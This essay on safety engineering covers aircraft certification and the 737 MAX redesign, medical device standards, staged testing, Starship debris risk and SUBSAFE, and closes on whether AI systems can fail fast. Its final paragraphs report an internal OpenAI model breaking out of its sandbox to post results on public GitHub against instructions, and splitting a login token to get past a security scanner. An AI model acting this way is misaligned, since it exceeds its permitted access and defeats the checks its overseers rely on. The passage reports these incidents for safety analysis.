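The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had around 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them:

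1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

A failure's severity class determines how often it may happen. The FAA's December 2018 forecast implied about 0.0107 MCAS malfunctions per aircraft per year, or about 3.6 per million flight hours if an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year. That rate would meet the limit for a "major" failure, which is ten per million hours. It would be 36 times the limit for a "hazardous" failure and 3,600 times the limit for a "catastrophic" one. Boeing may have had a different estimate when it designed MCAS, but the limits are so far apart that the classification would usually matter more than the exact failure rate.

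Under the 2024 rule, a failure is hazardous if it leaves the crew so overworked that they "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely." To classify a failure, a manufacturer therefore has to know how crews will respond to it, and Boeing assumed that they would respond well.

A single failure, however unlikely, must also never cause a catastrophic failure. This rule protects passengers when the estimate of how often a part will fail is wrong. Even if a sensor fails a thousand times more often than its maker predicted, a design that meets the rule won't kill anyone unless something else fails separately. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

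A safeguard may already have failed without anyone knowing. Suppose an aircraft device and its backup each fail once in a million hours, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours. The chance that the backup is dead when the device fails is at most about 1 in 1,000, so the aircraft loses both no more than about once in a billion hours. If nobody checks the backup for 50,000 hours, the chance that it is dead rises to about 5%, and losing both becomes about fifty times as likely.

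When a pair of failures like this would be catastrophic and either one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the 2024 rule requires the manufacturer to show that adding further protection is impractical and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. After a hidden failure, the chance of the remaining failures must still be remote.

### Standards for medical devices

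Medical devices have no general limit like one in a billion. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on their risks, each manufacturer must identify hazards, estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, and set its own criteria for acceptable risk. This flexibility is useful for a standard that covers both thermometers and radiotherapy machines, but it also means a manufacturer can accept too much risk. As in the American military standard, safe design is the first choice for reducing risk, followed by protective measures, then warnings and training.

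IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, puts software in class A if a failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a minor injury, and class C if it could kill or seriously injure someone. The higher classes require more thorough development. The 2006 edition required manufacturers to assume, when choosing a class, that the software would fail, whereas AECL's safety analysis of the Therac-25 had in effect assumed that its software would not.

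Two further standards apply to a machine like the Therac-25. IEC 60601-1 requires electrical medical equipment to stay safe after any single fault. IEC 60601-2-1, for electron accelerators, requires two dose-monitoring systems, so that one can end the treatment if the other fails. Two monitors of the same type could still saturate together in an intense beam, as single ion chambers did at Tyler.

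### Why two parts can fail together

Suppose two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of the failures come from a cause that affects both, such as ice, both will fail about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. With λ as the failure rate of one sensor and β as the share of failures with a common cause,

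joint failures per hour ≈ λ² + βλ.

The second term is far larger than the first here, and using more reliable sensors of the same type would increase the ratio between them. Engineers therefore try to remove shared causes of failure by using separate power supplies, different types of equipment, and separate wiring routes. When the FAA re-examined the 737 MAX, it found that some wires controlling the stabilizer ran too close together, violating a 2007 rule. One short circuit could have affected several of them at once. Boeing rerouted the wiring in 12 places.

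Two sensors are also not enough to identify a faulty reading. If one reads 5 degrees and the other 25, a computer can detect the error but cannot determine which reading to use. With a third sensor, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two.

Comparing three sensors and rejecting the one that disagrees can fail when two of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight, killing all seven people on board. Water had entered two of its three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the aircraft. The water froze in flight, and both sensors stuck at nearly the same angle. The computers used those two readings and rejected the correct one, so the aircraft's stall protection did not work when the crew slowed down to test it.

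### When a system can stop

A radiotherapy machine can be fail-safe, but an airliner's essential controls must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault. This usually takes at least three independent channels, or two that can each detect their own faults, so that the pilots keep control if one channel fails.

Even when a machine has to keep running, some of its functions can be shut off, and MCAS is one of them. It makes the column feel heavier at high angles of attack. The aircraft needs it to meet handling rules, but pilots can fly and land without it. Boeing and the FAA also tested the aircraft's stall behaviour with MCAS off and found it acceptable. Designers can therefore let MCAS shut itself down whenever its data look doubtful.

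A system that shuts down too readily may be unavailable when someone needs it. In its comments on the 2024 rule, Canada's aviation regulator described a balance between availability (working when needed) and integrity (not doing the wrong thing). The choice is easy for MCAS, because a false activation is much more dangerous than a missing one, but it is harder for brakes, because braking at the wrong time and failing to brake can both kill people.

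Designers can also limit a controller's authority, meaning how far it can move what it controls. If a program can never push an aircraft's nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up, the pilot can counteract a wrong command, whatever caused it. The limit bounds the harm a wrong command can do, as fail-fast development requires.

The FAA's rule on thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, lets a manufacturer show either that the aircraft stays controllable if a reverser opens in flight, or that such an opening is extremely improbable. A consulting firm objected to the second option and cited three recent incidents. The FAA replied that no reverser had opened in flight in any of them, and that it had approved many designs under that option. Showing that the aircraft stays controllable is still safer, because it does not depend on an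 estimate of how often a reverser will open in flight.

### The redesigned MCAS

Boeing's redesign uses nearly all of these techniques. The table below follows the FAA's (2022) list of safety problems and their corrections.

| Hazard | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor reading starts MCAS | The flight computers compare both sensors and shut MCAS down if they disagree |
| MCAS pushes the nose down repeatedly | It can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high |
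| The stabilizer moves too far for the column to counter | MCAS stops while pilots still have enough control |
| A faulty flight computer moves the stabilizer | Each computer checks the other's commands and can block them |
| Pilots misread the failure | An alert on every aircraft when the sensors disagree, eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
| A repair shop returns a badly calibrated sensor | An independent check after each repair, and a test of both sensors before the aircraft returned to service |

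If the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers turn MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the sensors and in the airflow on each side of the nose. The check would miss an error of 4 degrees, but it would have stopped MCAS on the two Lion Air flights, where the readings differed by about 20 degrees, and on flight 302, where they differed by 59 degrees.

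MCAS can still run on one sensor, but only if the aircraft has detected an electrical fault in the other and is ignoring it. This differs from the original mistake because the computers have identified the faulty sensor. On the crash flights, they had labelled the false readings as valid. The remaining sensor is extremely unlikely to fail independently on the same flight, and if it did, MCAS could push the nose down only once.

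MCAS now acts only if the angle of attack rises from low to high after the flaps are up, so a sensor already stuck at a high reading would not trigger it. Pressing the trim switches no longer resets MCAS so that it can activate again, and MCAS cannot move the stabilizer more than 2.5 degrees in total during one high-angle event. Errors therefore can no longer build up over repeated activations while the reading stays high.

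The redesign limits MCAS's authority over the stabilizer. The flight computers store the stabilizer's position when MCAS first acts. If the stabilizer moves too far from that position, they turn MCAS off, and the pilots can keep the aircraft level with the column alone, without the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect this limit to be needed, given the other changes, but it protects passengers if someone has misjudged those changes.

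The 737 MAX's two flight control computers now monitor each other. Each calculates the trim command that the other should be giving. If the calculated and actual commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that found the difference takes over and blocks the other. MCAS moves the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a faulty command at that speed would move it only about a quarter of a degree before it was blocked. Both computers use the same data for this check, so it cannot detect a false sensor reading. During flight tests, small differences in the computers' data also caused the new monitor to turn on a warning light by mistake, and Boeing had to revise the software again.

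In its August 2020 draft, the FAA wanted to ensure that crews could recognise a sensor failure and respond to it. The final version set a stricter aim, that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Pilots still get alerts and training.

### What regulators have changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, and about any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic. The earlier rules apparently let Boeing withhold its 2012 simulator result, which it would now have to disclose. The act also limits how much certification work on critical features the FAA can delegate before it has checked the manufacturer's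 assumptions about human behaviour.

The NTSB (2019) had asked for changes to those assumptions. It wanted manufacturers to consider how all the alarms in a cockpit would affect pilots during a failure, and the FAA to develop reliable ways to test claims about how pilots would respond. It also recommended systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

The 2024 rule on safety assessments took effect that September. It put the ban on catastrophic single failures into the general regulation for aircraft systems; the FAA had previously relied on guidance. Aircraft must now give crews information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act, and under the accompanying guidance, manufacturers should identify and justify the assumptions and data behind their assessments. The FAA was responding to NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014, and a working group had finished its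 proposals on hidden failures in 2010, so the rule was not mainly a response to the 737 MAX. European regulators adopted similar requirements in January 2020.

The FAA certified two more versions of the 737 MAX in 2026, the MAX 7 on 3 August and the MAX 10 on 20 October. For the MAX 7, the FAA performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors (FAA, 2026). The MAX 10 is the first airliner to meet the full requirements of the 2020 act, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. It has what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which makes a synthetic estimate of the angle from other measurements and so can help show which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong.

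A 2022 law extends these safeguards to the whole 737 MAX fleet, according to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). The FAA's notice to airlines lists the synthetic system and a way for pilots to turn off stall and overspeed warnings. New aircraft must have both from 20 October 2027, and every 737 MAX registered in the United States must have them from 20 October 2029. The company that holds the aircraft's type certificate pays for both, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

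The last deadline for fixing the false alarms that distracted both crews falls more than ten years after the second crash. That delay would be much harder to defend if the redesigned MCAS still needed a quick response from a distracted crew.

### Certification approved the first MCAS

Someone who favours releasing early could fairly object that certification does not guarantee safety. Boeing already had severity classes, hazard assessments and a regulator, and 346 people still died in the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA also missed the wiring that did not comply with its own rule.

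The original assessment went wrong mainly because its "major" rating assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which nobody had shown to be realistic. Engineers can calculate correctly from a wrong assumption and still approve a dangerous design, so someone with the power to stop the project has to challenge the assumptions.

The second review is evidence that the method can work. Boeing and the FAA reanalysed the whole trim system and found that a rare fault in a flight computer could also require a quick response from pilots. As far as anyone knows, they corrected the fault before it had caused an accident, which fail-fast development could not have done. But the FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on the review, while the fleet was grounded and under worldwide scrutiny. Regulators cannot examine every new feature that closely, so they have to identify the few that could kill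 people.

### Standards can become a ceiling

Leveson and Turner warned in 1993 that companies may limit their safety work if they feel that following a standard fulfils their legal and moral duties. Strict standards can also require outdated techniques and shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the government. MCAS fits the first warning well, because Boeing did not use the second angle-of-attack sensor and the "major" rating did not require it to.

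Regulators can reduce this danger by specifying the result and leaving the design to the manufacturer. The FAA used the term "fault tolerance" in part of its 2024 rule because "redundancy" might have implied that manufacturers had to install a duplicate. The same part requires manufacturers to show that more protection would be impractical, even if they have met a numerical target.

Customers can also demand more than the minimum. Leveson and Turner credit the Therac-25's users with finding its problems and forcing AECL to respond. In 1987, J. A. Rawlinson, a physicist at the Ontario Cancer Institute, proposed that an independent panel analyse each new type of accelerator before hospitals used it. The US Air Force required contractors on its space systems to give users a report on hazards, safety-related failures during testing, and corrections. Leveson and Turner thought the full Air Force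 programme impractical for commercial products but suggested that governments require something similar. Airlines would have learned from such a report on MCAS that the system relied on one sensor.

Abandoning standards would leave each company to decide how much to spend on safety. AECL left out hardware interlocks that its earlier machine had, and no standard required it to keep them.

### What formal verification can prove

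In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program, or at least a model of it, always behaves as specified. Such a proof can cover every case, whereas each test covers only one. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in an Amazon database that had survived extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing. It also describes an error that researchers found in the sorting programs of two popular programming languages.

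They also give two almost identical programs, one in the language Haskell and one in OCaml, that multiply the whole numbers from 1 to 30. The Haskell program gives the correct 33-digit answer, but the OCaml program gives a wrong 18-digit answer because the true result is too large for the space OCaml sets aside for an ordinary whole number. The Therac-25's counter failed for the same reason when it went from 255 back to 0. An attempt to prove that the software always checked the turntable before turning on the beam would have failed at that point and exposed the fault.

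A proof that the MCAS software met its specification would not have exposed its main fault, because the software did what Boeing had asked. It moved the stabilizer when its sensor showed a high angle of attack, and it started again after the pilots released the trim switches. Leveson and Turner considered the Therac-25 unusual among computer-related accidents because it involved coding errors, so MCAS is the more typical case.

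Bernardi and colleagues mention a case from England's breast-screening programme, in which the national specification and the computer system defined a woman's age differently, so some women did not receive a final invitation. The British government estimated in 2018 that this might have shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women. If programmers had proved the software correct against the wrong definition of age, the same women would still have missed their invitations.

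Formal verification is most useful after a hazard analysis has supplied the right requirement. Suppose Boeing's engineers had required that MCAS never move the stabilizer by more than 2.5 degrees in total before the angle of attack returns to normal, whatever its sensor reads and whatever the pilots do. A program that checks every possible sequence of events would have found that the original design could violate this requirement within a few steps: the sensor sticks at a high reading, MCAS acts, a pilot briefly presses the trim switch, and five seconds later MCAS acts again.

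## How safety-critical systems are tested, released and changed

Engineers who build safety-critical systems deliberately make them fail, early and often, in tests where a failure can hurt nobody or where a few volunteers have agreed to a limited risk. Once a system is in service, they treat every change to it as a possible new hazard. Uncrewed test rockets are the hardest case, because engineers learn a great deal from their failures, but the debris can fall on people who never agreed to the risk.

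### Failures that engineers arrange

In fault injection, engineers deliberately give a system a false reading, a broken wire or a corrupted value and watch how it responds. David Judd did this at Yakima in 1987 when he restored the Therac-25's old software and aimed the beam at plastic, so that an overdose would damage only the plastic. Boeing skipped this step when it tested MCAS in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly.

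Web companies also inject faults. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program switches off the company's servers at random while customers are watching films. Other servers normally take over, and if they don't, some customers' films stop. Injecting a fault into a radiotherapy machine during treatment could injure the patient, so engineers have to run such tests when no patient is in the room.

A simulator limits the harm from a failed test because nobody leaves the ground. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot reacted too slowly in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", so the company learned about the problem without a crash. But a simulator reproduces only the effects that someone has programmed into it.

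Manufacturers also test real hardware until it breaks. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 built only for ground tests until one snapped at about 1.45 times the greatest load expected in service. The requirement was 1.5 times, so Airbus strengthened the design with about 30 kg of extra material. Airlines might have flown the aircraft for decades without discovering the weakness, because flights almost never come near that load. The test works because engineers know that load breaks a wing and can keep increasing it. It is much harder to make an unknown fault in a program appear.

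### Trials on people

Laboratory work cannot show exactly what a new drug will do to people, so developers test it on people in stages. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 volunteers, phase 2 up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 several hundred to several thousand. Websites also release changes in stages, but in drug development animal tests come first, an ethics committee has to approve the plan, and the participants know they are in an experiment.

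Testing in stages limits harm only if the wait between stages is longer than the time the harm takes to appear. In March 2006, doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, about ten minutes apart. The dose was one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. All six men fell violently ill within 90 minutes and later suffered organ failure, though all survived. They had all received the drug before it was clear that something was wrong. Waiting a day after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

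Larger trials have stopping rules, which set out in advance what evidence will end the trial early. In the 1980s, American doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared these drugs with a placebo, and in 1989 its monitoring board stopped testing two of them. Both drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, but in the final count 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, more than twice the rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

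A board monitoring a drug trial cannot stop it the first time the results look bad, because repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If the board checks the results five times and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a drug with no effect has about a 14% chance of causing at least one. Boards therefore require stronger evidence at early checks. Their members are also independent of the drug's developer. A similar stopping rule for the 737 MAX in December 2018 could have specified in advance what evidence would ground the fleet.

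### Fifteen flights of Starship

SpaceX develops Starship, a two-stage rocket it intends to fully reuse, by flying prototypes early and expecting to lose some. After the second flight, the company said that "success comes from what we learn", according to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima.

Hively (2026) points out in *How many SpaceX Starship rocket tests have failed?* that the question has no clear-cut answer. One common count is five failures in 15 tests (Flights 1, 2, 7, 8 and 9). A stricter count also includes Flight 3, whose upper stage rolled out of control, and Flights 12 and 13, which lost their boosters.

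| Flights | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | April and November 2023 | Both rockets broke up during the climb |
| 3 | March 2024 | Reached its planned path; both stages broke up on the way down |
| 4 to 6 | June to November 2024 | Both stages came down under control; on Flight 5 the launch tower caught the booster |
| 7 and 8 | January and March 2025 | Upper stages broke up, and debris fell over the Caribbean region; the tower caught both boosters |
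| 9 | May 2025 | Upper stage leaked fuel, lost control and broke up over the Indian Ocean; the booster was also lost |
| 10 and 11 | August and October 2025 | Both stages came down under control |
| 12 and 13 | May and July 2026 | First flights of a new version; upper stages came down under control, boosters hit the sea at high speed |
| 14 | September 2026 | Reached orbit for the first time and released 26 satellites |
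| 15 | November 2026 | Reached orbit; the tower caught an upper stage for the first time |

The first launch wrecked much of the pad, and SpaceX installed a system that floods it with water. The launch also exposed a more dangerous weakness in the flight termination system, which every such rocket carries so that it can be destroyed if it goes off course. The system fired on Flight 1, the first time SpaceX needed it, but the rocket stayed in one piece for another 40 seconds. SpaceX reworked the system, and on Flight 2 it destroyed an upper stage that was in trouble.

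Repairs did not always work the first time. A propellant leak destroyed Flight 7's upper stage, and Flight 8 failed at about the same point for what SpaceX described as a different reason. The FAA then found that the company had "satisfactorily addressed the causes" of Flight 8's failure (Via Satellite, 2025), but Flight 9 also leaked and broke up. After Flight 12's booster failed, the FAA halted launches pending an investigation led by SpaceX (Spaceflight Now, *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches*, 2026). The FAA closed its review on 13 July (BNN Bloomberg, *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026), but the next booster also hit the water too fast.

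The two boosters lost in 2026 hurt nobody because they came down in a part of the Gulf of Mexico that was closed for the launch. SpaceX could therefore risk a repair that didn't work, whereas AECL and Boeing would have been risking the lives of patients and passengers. The failures were also informative, because a fault that stops a prototype's engine from relighting would do the same in a finished rocket. Starship reached orbit three years and five months after its first launch. The method has worked for developing a rocket, though nobody can say whether more analysis and fewer flights would have taken longer.

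### When a test stops being contained

Before a launch, the FAA closes an aircraft hazard area large enough that the chance of debris hitting an aircraft does not exceed one in a million. It may also plan a debris response area further out, which stays open to traffic unless the rocket fails. The FAA's *Debris Response Areas* explains that controllers then order aircraft out. Because aircraft may already be inside the response area when the rocket fails, they are protected only if someone notices the failure and clears the sky in time.

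On 16 January 2025, Flight 7's upper stage exploded, and debris fell for roughly 50 minutes. According to FAA documents described by To Vima, SpaceX did not immediately use the hotline for reporting such failures, and controllers in Miami first heard of the explosion from pilots who could see it. The response area took effect four minutes after the rocket stopped sending data, and SpaceX confirmed 15 minutes later that the vehicle was breaking up. The planned area covered only American airspace with radar, so a pocket of foreign airspace stayed open despite facing the same danger.

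*We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) found 21 aircraft that appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the zone, which stayed closed for 86 minutes. Three others, with about 450 people on board, ran short of fuel and flew through it. Two aircraft came so close together that a controller had to intervene. ProPublica reported that debris also landed on beaches and roads in the Turks and Caicos Islands and damaged a car.

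SpaceX's statement that "no aircraft have been put at risk" is too strong, even if the chance of a direct hit was small, because one FAA report called the controllers' extra workload a "potential extreme safety risk". No debris hit an aircraft, and the airline Iberia said its flight crossed after everything had fallen. Outsiders cannot easily check SpaceX's statement. The company used tourists' videos to help track the debris, and the FAA refused to release information on where it fell (Vogell and Philip, 2026, *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*).

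A test is contained if people outside it would be safe even if nobody noticed a failure. SpaceX's Flight 7 was not contained, because the safety of passengers on nearby planes depended on quick detection, alert controllers and spare fuel. Vogell and colleagues call these passengers "unwitting participants in SpaceX's test". Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, they had not agreed to take part.

The FAA allowed Flight 8 before an expert panel had finished reviewing the January explosion, though the agency first closed the gap in foreign airspace. For Flight 9, it extended the hazard area to about 1,600 nautical miles. In January 2026, the FAA's *SAFO 26001* (2026) warned pilots to take "extreme caution" near response areas. ProPublica found that it was the first of some 245 safety alerts over two decades to address rocket launches.

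The FAA has since relaxed another limit. Some aircraft may cross the outer parts of a hazard area, and until June 2026 the FAA allowed 6,412 such crossings a year. It was then 95% confident of no fatal accident in 80 years, according to Head (2026), in *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*. If r is the expected number of fatal accidents a year,

e^(−80r) = 0.95, so r ≈ 0.00064,

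or one accident in about 1,560 years. Divided among 6,412 aircraft, that is one chance in ten million for each crossing.

This is a small risk, and traffic had reached only about 30% of the cap. But without a cap, the total risk grows with the number of launches. FAA officials had estimated that 640 launches and re-entries a year would reach the limit, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, has spoken of as many as 10,000 Starship launches a year by 2030. If each launch exposed as many aircraft as the FAA assumed, there would be about one fatal accident a century, and a 55% chance of at least one in 80 years. More reliable rockets would lower the risk, and launches may never reach the number Musk gave.

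Containment will also become harder as Starship begins returning to land. An upper stage coming back to Texas affects air routes over Mexico and the American Southwest for about 3,700 nautical miles, according to an FAA environmental review. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reports that SpaceX allowed the return on Flight 15 only if controllers had confirmed that the systems needed for re-entry and landing were healthy, a condition that works like an interlock. The landing succeeded, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). SpaceX also had a fallback for the booster, which it brought down in the sea after calling off the catch, according to Dinner (2026) in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. But a check before re-entry cannot reveal a fault that starts during re-entry, when the vehicle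 may already be above a city.

### Why a small change needs a new analysis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traced 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software. In 192 of them, or 79%, the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. These figures cover only known defects and do not measure what share of changes went wrong, but they show that an update can be as dangerous as a new product.

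Engineers rerun earlier tests after every change to see whether anything has stopped working, a practice called regression testing. Under configuration control, they also record exactly which version of each part is in each machine, and nobody may change a part without approval.

A change to a system requires a new hazard analysis as well as testing, because existing tests check for the dangers that were known when they were written. In 2016, Boeing let MCAS move the stabilizer further and removed the G-force condition for activating it. The revised system could have passed every test written for the earlier version without revealing the new danger.

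Moving unchanged software to a new machine is also a change. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused navigation software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, it failed in this order:

1. A routine that was needed only before lift-off kept running for the first 40 seconds of flight, as it had on Ariane 4.
2. Ariane 5 built up sideways speed much faster, and a number in the routine grew too large for the space set aside for it.
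3. The backup navigation unit detected the error and shut down. The main unit, with the same software, did so a fraction of a second later.
4. The main unit sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer read as the rocket's position.
5. The computer swivelled the engines to correct an error that did not exist, and the rocket broke up.

Both of Ariane 5's navigation units were fail-fast components and stopped as designed, but this didn't help because the spare had the same fault. Engineers had left that number unprotected because Ariane 4 could never fly fast enough sideways to exceed the limit. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but nobody checked it against Ariane 5's flight path. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. They also say that rewriting software to get a clean, simple design may be safer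 than reusing it.

Reusing hardware can also lead a regulator to require more precautions. The FAA enlarged the hazard areas for Starship's Flight 9 for two reasons, one of which was SpaceX's plan to fly a used booster for the first time, according to *SpaceX gets updated Starship launch license but still awaits Flight 9 approval*.

### Short cycles before release

Engineers can do all of this and still run the program early in its development. IBM wrote the space shuttle's main flight software for NASA in 17 rounds of about eight weeks each, over 31 months, and finished before the first flight in 1981. Each round produced a working version that engineers could test on the ground, and later rounds took in requirements that had changed. By the mid-1990s, the latest 11 versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had 17 known errors in total. At Jim Gray's guess of one surviving bug per thousand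 lines, each version would have had about 420. The comparison is rough, since some errors may not have been found, but it shows that engineers can work in short cycles and still be very careful.

Makers of medical devices have had similar experiences. Engineers at Abbott Laboratories compared two of the company's projects in 2009 and estimated that short cycles had cut costs by 35% to 50%. They concluded that the approach suited regulated devices best. An industry body published guidance on it in 2012, and the FDA recognised that guidance the following year. Abbott's evidence is one company's report on its own work, and it covers cost better than injuries.

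Teams on these projects send a new version to a laboratory every few weeks, but release one to patients or astronauts only after the full set of safety checks. They get most of the benefits of fail-fast development, including early discovery of mistakes and easy corrections, without relying on the public to find bugs.

### Reporting near misses and stopping work

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

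The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets any pilot or controller report a safety problem in confidence. NASA runs it, so reports do not go to the FAA, which could punish the people who write them. NASA removes names before sharing any report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, they cannot show how often a problem occurs, but one good report can be enough to reveal it.

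People also need authority to act on what they see. On American aircraft carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck can halt a landing. Fritz Hager had the authority to take the Therac-25 in Tyler out of service, and he did so within minutes of the second overdose. Morton Thiokol's engineers could only argue against launching *Challenger*, and their managers overruled them.

### What SUBSAFE checks, and what it doesn't

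Sullivan (2003) told Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* what the US Navy believes sank the submarine *Thresher*. At her last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of about 3,000 brazed pipe joints, on the understanding that testing would not delay the ship. Of the tested joints, 14% were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 joints on board were bad. She went to sea anyway, and the Navy thinks at least one joint gave way during a deep dive. Seawater shorted out electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the system meant to bring her to the surface. All 129 people on board died.

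The Navy immediately limited how deep every submarine could dive until it understood the loss. The limit kept the fleet working while reducing the harm a similar failure could do. The FAA had no such middle course with the 737 MAX. Two months later, the Navy created SUBSAFE.

Under SUBSAFE, workers sign a record of each weld, test and part, and the Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine. The Navy will not certify work without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done." Anyone who opens a certified system for repair has to document the job and restore the system to its certified condition. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule but cannot waive a technical requirement. Only a separate group of engineers can do that, and a third office audits both.

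These rules did not prevent complacency. In the mid-1980s, after a series of incidents, reviewers found that people had become lax because of past success and had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy discovered this through audits, without losing a certified submarine.

SUBSAFE's loss record is impressive, but it supports the programme much less decisively than the usual comparison implies. That comparison uses an earlier rate of one loss every three years, based on the 16 submarines the Navy lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, many of them primitive boats from the early decades. Between 1946 and 1963 the Navy lost three, or one every six years. At that rate, the chance of no losses in the next 54 years is e^(−9), about 1 in 8,000. But a battery fire sank one of the three and a collision sank another. Only the *Thresher* clearly sank from the kind of defect SUBSAFE targets,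 and at a rate of one loss in 18 years, the chance of none in 54 years is 5%.

SUBSAFE also covers only watertightness and the ability to surface, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Sullivan says that the *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, probably sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed. A count of lost submarines also does not include every serious event. The Navy removed the three most senior people on the USS *South Dakota* after a reported grounding, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Removes Command Triad From Attack Sub After a Reported Grounding* (2026).

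### The lives that delay costs

The best objection to this caution is that people also die waiting for new treatments. In 1992, Joseph Lau and colleagues calculated that eight trials with 2,432 patients had together shown by 1973 that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, cut the odds of dying after a heart attack by about a quarter. Nobody had combined their results at the time. Researchers enrolled another 34,542 patients in 25 more trials by 1988, and doctors adopted the drug widely only towards the end of that period.

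A large Italian trial found in 1986 that streptokinase saved 2.3 patients in every hundred. At that rate, if half of those later patients did not receive the drug, about 400 people died in the comparison groups who might have lived. Many more must have died outside the trials. This estimate relies on hindsight, since the early trials were small and a cautious doctor in 1973 could have doubted them. But the evidence existed, and the remedy was to read it sooner. The trial of the drugs for irregular heartbeats showed that giving heart patients untested drugs would not have been a good alternative.

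Regulators faced the same problem with the Therac-25. When they told hospitals to stop routine use in February 1987, they left an exception for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk. Suppose the machine gave an overdose in one treatment out of 20,000. A patient who needed 25 treatments would have about a 1 in 800 chance of an overdose. If going without radiotherapy raised that patient's risk of dying by ten percentage points, refusing treatment would be 80 times as dangerous as using the machine, even if every overdose were fatal. But if another hospital could provide the same treatment the next week, using the Therac-25 would be hard to justify.

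Leveson and Turner write that deciding when to forbid a device that also saves lives "has no simple answer" and that engineering alone cannot settle it. The 1987 exception was still sensible, because the same patient bore the risk and received the benefit, and the doctor who weighed them knew that the machine could deliver an overdose. Passengers on the 737 MAX in early 2019 had not weighed the risk against the benefit, and most could have taken another aircraft.

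## Whether AI systems meet the conditions for failing fast

Whether an AI system can safely fail fast depends mostly on what it can affect and who checks its work. A program that drafts emails meets all five conditions if someone reads each draft before sending it. Driverless cars and AI agents with internet access do not, because a single failure can do serious harm before anyone steps in. (An agent is a program that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.)

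### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, releases AI models in steps, watches what happens in real use and applies the lessons to the next model, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected highly capable AI to arrive in one sudden jump. It would then have learned little from weaker systems about the dangerous one, so it treated them with extra caution and at first withheld its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. It argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because, if each system is only slightly more capable than the last, its faults will show up while the stakes are low and the lessons will apply to the next one.

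OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides the best recent evidence for this. In limited use inside the company, a model built to work alone for long periods behaved in ways that no existing test had caught. It often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, where earlier models had given up. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and posted them on the public site GitHub instead. In another case, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later. It wrote openly that it did this to get past the scanner.

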